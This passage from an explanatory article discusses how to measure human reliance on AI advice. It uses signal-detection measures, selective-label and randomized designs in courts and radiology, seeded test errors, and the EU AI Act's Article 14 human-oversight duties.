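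Berger and colleagues blame both poor discrimination and too little use of advice. On these averages, too little use of advice matters much more. But the averages pool datasets that can differ, and they cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people's criterion was already close to neutral. Advised people could have matched the tree on that dataset only with much better discrimination.

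The tree also did no better than the AI alone on these averages. It corrected the AI in about 6% of all cases (47% of 13%) and overruled a correct AI answer in another 6% (29% of 21%). An organisation that only wants accuracy could therefore have used the AI alone in a typical dataset, but not in datasets where people were more accurate than the AI.

### Predicting which procedure will win

Berger and colleagues also derived formulas for the accuracy of the two procedures. Let h be a person's accuracy alone and a the AI's, and let H and F be the shares of right and wrong advice that people adopt in disagreements. Then

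$$A_{\text{advice}} = ha + h(1-a)(1-F) + (1-h)\,a\,H$$

$$A_{\text{tree}} = ha + h(1-a)\,h + (1-h)\,a\,h$$

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right.

When people and the AI are equally accurate, the advised person does better only if H − F is greater than 2h − 1. With a neutral criterion, the person's d′ for judging advice must therefore exceed an unbiased tie-breaker's d′ for judging cases. A d′ of about 0.5 is enough if both the people and the AI are right 60% of the time, but the person needs a d′ of about 2 if both are right 84% of the time. Few people will reach a d′ of 2 in disagreements, where their own evidence already points away from the AI's answer.

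The formulas assume that people and the AI make independent errors, that all the people are equally able, and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. Independence is the weakest assumption, because tie-breakers tend to fail on the same cases as the AI. With average accuracies of 69% for people and 77% for the AI, the formulas predict an advantage of 6.6 points for the tree, about 1.5 times the observed advantage.

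The formulas correctly predicted the better procedure in 37 of 41 comparisons, but always predicting the tree would have been right about as often, because the tree did better in all ten main comparisons and in most of the others. The formulas also use each dataset's observed values of H and F, so the test mainly checks whether the simplifying assumptions distort the result, not whether anyone could forecast it.

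For four of the datasets, H and F are rough estimates. The advised people in these studies gave no answer before seeing the advice, so Berger and colleagues inferred how many had switched by comparing them with an unaided group on each case. If everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, they set the switching rate to zero. This counts cases where nobody needed to switch as cases where everybody refused, which makes people look more reluctant to switch than they were. They also set the rate to zero when advised people had moved away from the AI's answer.

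### The tree against explained advice

Four of the datasets also contained groups that saw explanations, 16 groups in total. The tree was more accurate than 11 of these groups, about equal to two and less accurate than three. Explanations had no consistent effect on discrimination or bias across the datasets.

The count of 11 overstates the tree's advantage. Three of the wins are over groups in the hotel-review study who saw highlighted words, a heatmap or example reviews but not the AI's label, which the tree used. In four others, the probability that the tree's advantage exceeded one percentage point was only 51% to 55%. The remaining four wins are fairly clear, including one over dermatologists who saw explained diagnoses of skin lesions.

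All three losses come from the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time, which is close to guessing, so they couldn't reliably break ties. People who saw the label and read that the AI was about 87% accurate beat the tree by six points. The AI was so much more accurate than unaided people that anything that led them to accept its labels more often helped.

The tie-breaker's accuracy matters for the same reason. Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their unaided accuracy, using the studies in which the same people worked with and without advice. With tie-breakers of mixed ability, the tree beat advice by 8 points for the least accurate third, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the most accurate. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, the tree did worse than advice for all three groups, by 1 to 3.3 points. Berger and colleagues therefore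 suggest having senior staff break ties.

The extra accuracy required extra work, since 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a second person, whereas each advised person worked alone. A fairer trial would give the advised group the same additional hours, for example by having a second advised person review the cases where the first overrode the AI.

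## Measuring reliance in hospitals, courts and other workplaces

In nearly all experiments so far, the researchers knew the right answer to every case. In workplaces, the right answer often becomes known late, or only for some cases. Good tools also make few errors, and people rarely record what they would have decided without the tool's advice. An evaluator therefore has to find substitutes for the missing information before calculating any of the measures.

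### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Courts have this problem in a severe form. Suppose a risk tool labels defendants by whether they are likely to miss their court date, and a judge decides whom to detain until trial. A detained defendant cannot miss court, so nobody learns whether the label was right. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical defendants, including what would have happened to those the judge detained:

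| Tool's label | If released, would | Defendants | Detained | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Miss court (label right) | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| High risk | Appear (label wrong) | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Low risk | Appear (label right) | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| Low risk | Miss court (label wrong) | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The judge accepts a "high risk" label by detaining the defendant and a "low risk" label by releasing them. Someone who knew everything in the table would get different acceptance rates from an evaluator who sees only the released defendants:

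| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 590 of 700 (84%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Released defendants only | 450 of 510 (88%) | 80 of 180 (44%) | 1.33 |

The second row contains no information about the judge's ability to recognise wrong advice, though it makes that ability look much better than it is. Every released defendant with a "high risk" label counts as a rejection, and every one with a "low risk" label as an acceptance. A judge who released a random half of the defendants would have a true d′ of 0 but an apparent d′ of 1.0.

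Economists call this the selective labels problem. It also affects medicine, because doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill.

### Giving the advice to a random half of cases

Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose a court shows the judge the tool's score in a random half of cases, with these results:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Without score | With score | Difference |
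|---|---|---|---|
| Released and missed court | 165 | 140 | −25 |
| Released and appeared | 530 | 550 | +20 |
| Detained | 305 | 310 | +5 |

Because the assignment is random, about the same number of defendants in each group would miss court if released. If 25 fewer of these defendants were released in the group with the score, the judge must have detained 25 more of them. Similarly, if 20 more defendants were released and appeared in court, the judge needlessly detained 20 fewer. The score therefore led to 45 more correct decisions per 1,000, although nobody knows what any detained defendant would have done. This assumes that the score affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision.

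The experiment shows how many errors the score prevents, but the evaluator still can't calculate the judge's d′ with or without the score, because d′ depends on how many defendants would miss court if released. If 300 of every 1,000 would, the score raises the judge's d′ for deciding whom to detain from 0.57 to 0.87. If 400 would, it raises d′ from 1.41 to 1.77.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to data from a trial in which a judge received risk assessments in randomly chosen cases. They found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the risk score would have made classification worse.

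### Multi-reader studies in radiology

Radiologists can reread old cases, so evaluators can choose images that already have a reference diagnosis. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists read the same images with and without AI, usually weeks apart so that they forget their first answers. They rate how likely disease is in each image. Each radiologist's ratings give one ROC curve with AI and one without, and studies usually report the change in the area under the curve, averaged across radiologists.

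The analysis has to treat both the radiologists and the images as samples, because a hospital wants to know how the tool will work with other staff and other patients. With R readers and C cases, the variance of the average change is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reader}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{C} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{RC}$$

where the three terms in σ² measure how much the AI's effect varies between readers, between cases and for other reasons. Suppose the three standard deviations are 0.04, 0.3 and 0.6. With 10 readers and 100 cases, the standard error is 0.038. Doubling the readers lowers it to 0.034, while doubling the cases lowers it to 0.028. Which is the better investment depends on the task.

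A study of 11 radiologists, *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), reports sensitivity (the hit rate) and specificity (1 minus the false-alarm rate). The other columns follow from these under the equal-variance model:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 79.8% | 51.5% | 0.87 | −0.40 | 0.73 |
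| Radiologists with AI | 89.3% | 56.7% | 1.41 | −0.54 | 0.84 |
| AI alone | 92.0% | 72.7% | 2.01 | −0.40 | 0.92 |

With the AI's help, eight of the 11 radiologists became more accurate, but the radiologists were still much less accurate than the AI alone. Meyer and Kuchar's formula gives about 2.07 for ideal use of a yes-or-no aid, so the radiologists achieved a little less than half of the possible gain. They also became slightly more willing to report a positive finding, which the area under the curve alone wouldn't show.

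### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used both repeated readings and random assignment. They had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked with and without the AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Some read X-rays from different patients in each condition, some read the same patients' X-rays in all four conditions at least two weeks apart, and some saw the AI's output only after a first reading.

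Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors use it selectively. The researchers therefore compared each diagnosis with the combined assessment of five experienced specialists. This method gives every case a reference answer, but it counts a radiologist as wrong for noticing something the panel missed.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet giving them its predictions did not improve their average diagnostic quality, even though they moved their probability estimates toward the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologist was uncertain and did harm when the radiologist was confident. Clinical history did improve diagnoses, so radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

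Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two errors. The first is *automation neglect*, giving the AI's prediction too little weight relative to one's own evidence. By itself, this error only reduces the benefit of the AI. The second is treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own evidence when both come from the same X-ray, which can make decisions worse.

For example, suppose that half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and that a shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 70%, or odds of 2.33. The radiologist also knows the patient's history, which divides the odds by 3. The correct odds are then 0.78, a probability of 44%, so the radiologist should say "no pneumonia". The AI, whose only evidence is the shadow, reports 70%. This adds no information, but a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 2.33 again, reaches 64% and wrongly switches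 to "pneumonia". Giving the AI's report half that weight, by multiplying by the square root of 2.33 instead, still gives 54%, which leads to the same error.

Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement would assign most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI. Many more cases would go to radiologists using the AI if they learned to use its predictions correctly.

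Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data by converting each probability into a yes-or-no answer. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate alone gained more from AI than others with a similar confidence gap (the difference between average confidence and accuracy). Among radiologists with similar accuracy, a confidence gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with a gain about half a percentage point larger (p = 0.026).

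The second finding depends on how Martin measured calibration. A radiologist who is overconfident about some answers and underconfident about others can have an average gap of zero. When Martin used expected calibration error with ten bins instead, the association was weaker and no longer significant (p = 0.24).

### A hospital system that adopted AI

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed a real hospital system that introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists in an experiment, by contrast, know that their answers won't affect the patients. The AI moved suspicious scans to the front of the queue and displayed an orange alert. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists.

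When the AI reported a clot, radiologists agreed in 84% of cases. When it reported none, they agreed in 97%. These figures show how often radiologists accepted each label, but not how often they accepted right or wrong advice. If 84% of the AI's alerts were right, radiologists could have accepted every right alert and rejected every wrong one, or accepted 84% of both. If only 60 of every 100 alerts were right, they must have accepted at least 24 of the 40 wrong ones to reach 84%.

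Radiologists rejected 30% of alerts in the first year and 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that this could reflect learning or automation bias, a tendency to defer to the system. Learning would mainly lead radiologists to accept more correct alerts, while automation bias would lead them to accept more incorrect ones too, so separating the two would require knowing which alerts were correct.

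Follow-up scans could provide some of that information, but only 3.8% of the 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, a radiologist and the AI both reported no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may still have been correct, since treatment may have removed the clot. The patients who returned may also have differed from those who did not.

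The 84% also includes agreement that would have occurred without the AI. A hospital could measure this agreement by running the tool on scans taken before it was introduced and comparing the results with the original diagnoses. That would give a baseline similar to the unaided sessions in laboratory experiments, provided the patients and staff had not changed much.

### Separating skill from thresholds when cases arrive at random

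Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also found that some radiologists rejected half of the AI's alerts and others almost none. These differences could come from the radiologists' skill, their criterion or the patients they saw.

Quasi-random assignment removes the last explanation. In many emergency departments, whoever is on duty reads the next scan, so radiologists at the same place and time see similar patients on average. Let π be the share of patients with the disease, P the share that a radiologist diagnoses, and M the share that the radiologist sends home and who turn out to have it. Then

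$$H = 1 - \frac{M}{\pi}, \qquad F = \frac{P - \pi + M}{1 - \pi}$$

The second formula needs no information about which diagnoses were wrong. It subtracts the cases that the radiologist must have caught from all those diagnosed. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia:

| | Diagnosed | Missed | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist G | 12% | 3% | 70% | 6% | 2.12 |
| Radiologist J | 16% | 4% | 60% | 11% | 1.47 |

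Radiologist J diagnoses more patients than another radiologist but also misses more of those who are ill. A lower threshold alone would lead to more diagnoses and fewer misses, so the two radiologists must differ in skill.

David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu (2022) used this approach to study radiologists working without AI. They had data on 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, where radiologists receive cases nearly at random (*The role of diagnostic skill*, Microeconomic Insights). Skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to a summary by their institute, SIEPR at Stanford.

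The method works only if missed cases are later discovered. If a patient with a missed diagnosis recovers at home and never returns, the decision is counted as correct. An error in π also changes every estimate. To study reliance, an evaluator would compare H and F for the same radiologists before and after a tool becomes available. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to do this, using the staggered introduction of the AI across eight sites to estimate its effects on skill and on the balance between the two kinds of error.

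### Accidental errors in a score

Software faults sometimes show staff wrong advice about real people, which an ethics committee would never let researchers do deliberately. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff at a child-welfare hotline who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A fault caused the system to display some scores incorrectly. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

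This design doesn't depend on later outcomes, because the researchers can recalculate the score that each family should have received and treat a correctly displayed score as the signal. For example, if staff investigate 65% of calls with a correct high score and 45% of calls with a score that is high only by mistake, their d′ is 0.51. The measure shows whether staff notice a fault in the software, but not whether they notice when a correctly calculated score is wrong about a family, which may be much harder. Other information, such as the caller's account, might also have led staff to the same decision without any score.

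### Test cases with known answers

An evaluator who can't wait for a fault can create test cases. Airports already add images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags to check whether screeners notice them. An evaluator can test people who work with AI in the same way, by adding cases in which the AI's answer is known to be wrong.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), introduced earlier, used constructed images in a simulation. Its aid was right for 75% of bags. It never reported "no target" when a bag contained a weapon, but it sometimes gave a false alarm or marked the wrong object. Certified screeners agreed with 76% of its alarms and novices with 58%. Because 76% is close to the aid's 75% accuracy, the researchers suggest that the screeners judged its reliability better than the novices did.

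However, screeners also find more weapons without an aid, so they would agree with more of its alarms even if they never saw them. The d′ and c of the groups without the aid allow a rough estimate of this baseline, assuming that half of the aid's errors were false alarms and half were misplaced marks:

| | Screeners | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with alarms, with aid | 76% | 58% |
| Would agree without seeing the aid (calculated) | 62% | 41% |
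| Agree with "no target", with aid | 96% | 88% |
| Would agree without seeing the aid (calculated) | 94% | 89% |

The aid raised agreement with its alarms by about 14 percentage points for screeners and 17 for novices. Although screeners agreed with the aid more often than novices did, it doesn't seem to have influenced them more. This fits the finding that the aid significantly improved only the novices' detection.

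### What European law asks of human oversight

Legislators increasingly rely on people to catch AI errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

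These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The delay is partly due to late technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and lists the rest as still in development.

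*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as staff training and a stop button. This is easy to do, but a company could satisfy the whole checklist while its staff miss most errors. Alternatively, researchers could observe whether staff detect and override wrong outputs. This tests oversight directly, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the system.

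Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result even when oversight is poor, so it would be safer to require at least a small empirical test wherever errors could do serious harm.

### Measures for a compliance test

Article 14 doesn't name any measures, but each of its duties suggests one:

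| The overseer must be able to | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice faults | Predicted against actual accuracy for each type of case; detection of staged faults, with fault-free periods for comparison |
| Remain aware of automation bias | How far the criterion moves toward the AI's answer, compared with unaided decisions |
| Interpret the output | Calibration of the person's probability after seeing the AI's score |
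| Override the output | Shares of wrong and right outputs that the person overrides |
| Stop the system | Time taken to stop it in a staged failure, and the number of needless stops |

Evaluating an overseer's decisions to override an AI requires knowing what share of wrong outputs and what share of right outputs the overseer rejects, and judging how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and an overseer rejects 60% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. The overseer catches 30 errors but rejects 95 right outputs. If rejecting an output means giving the opposite answer, this oversight reduces harm only if accepting a wrong output is more than about three times as harmful as reversing a right one.

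The test should also record whether overseers believe the system's advice, separately from whether they follow it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), points out that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Their acceptance of wrong advice would then look like a failure to detect errors, although better training in detection wouldn't help.

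### How many seeded errors a test needs

The number of errors that an evaluator has to add, or seed, depends on the pass mark and on how far above it good overseers are. The table gives approximate numbers for a test that someone exactly at the pass mark has a 5% chance of passing, and someone at the higher level has an 80% chance. The rows for d′ assume a neutral criterion and four right outputs for each wrong one:

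| Pass mark | Level of a good overseer | Seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| d′ of 1 | d′ of 2 | 20 |
| d′ of 1 | d′ of 1.5 | 60 |
| Rejects 80% of errors | Rejects 90% | 80 |
| Rejects 90% of errors | Rejects 95% | 180 |

The first row is optimistic because the usual standard error for d′ is unreliable with so few errors. A sensible minimum for judging one person would be about 50 seeded errors and 200 right outputs, which is the two-hour session calculated earlier. Testing against a demanding pass mark, such as 90%, takes several sessions.

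A test of a whole department can use fewer errors per person, but it should not show everyone the same ones. Suppose 20 people each see 10 errors and 40 correct outputs, their true d′ values have a standard deviation of 0.5, and wrong outputs vary in how convincing they are by the same amount. The standard error of the average d′ is about 0.23 if everyone sees the same 10 errors, and about 0.17 if each person's 10 are drawn from a pool of 100. The best pool consists of mistakes the tool has actually made, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

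An evaluator also has to choose between running a separate test session and hiding seeded errors in normal work. People may be more alert in a session they know is a test, and a high share of errors may make them stricter than usual. Hidden errors avoid both problems, but they accumulate slowly. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists eventually each read about 10 of the relevant scans a month. If one scan in 50 contained a seeded error, it would take about 20 years to collect 50 errors from one radiologist. Hidden errors are therefore practical for testing departments, or individuals who handle many cases a day. The hospital would also need a reliable way to correct each false result before it affected a patient's treatment.
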